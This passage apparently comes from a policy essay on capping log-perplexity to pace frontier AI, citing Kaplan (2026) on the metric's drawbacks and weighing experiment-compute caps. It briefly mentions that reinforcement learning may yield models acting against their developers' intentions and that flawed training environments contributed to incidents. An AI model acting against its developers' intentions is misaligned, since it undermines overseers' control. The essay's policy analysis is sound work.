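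Deliberate evasion would be harder to prevent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Log-perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company could adjust its training to worsen the score without making the model less capable. A limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

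If Ivanov's result holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, because post-training would continue. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit was in place, as Lorica notes, and use them as soon as it rose. A cap on experiment compute would slow both post-training and the development of these methods. It could therefore complement a limit on perplexity, especially if reinforcement learning continues to need experiments as large as today's.
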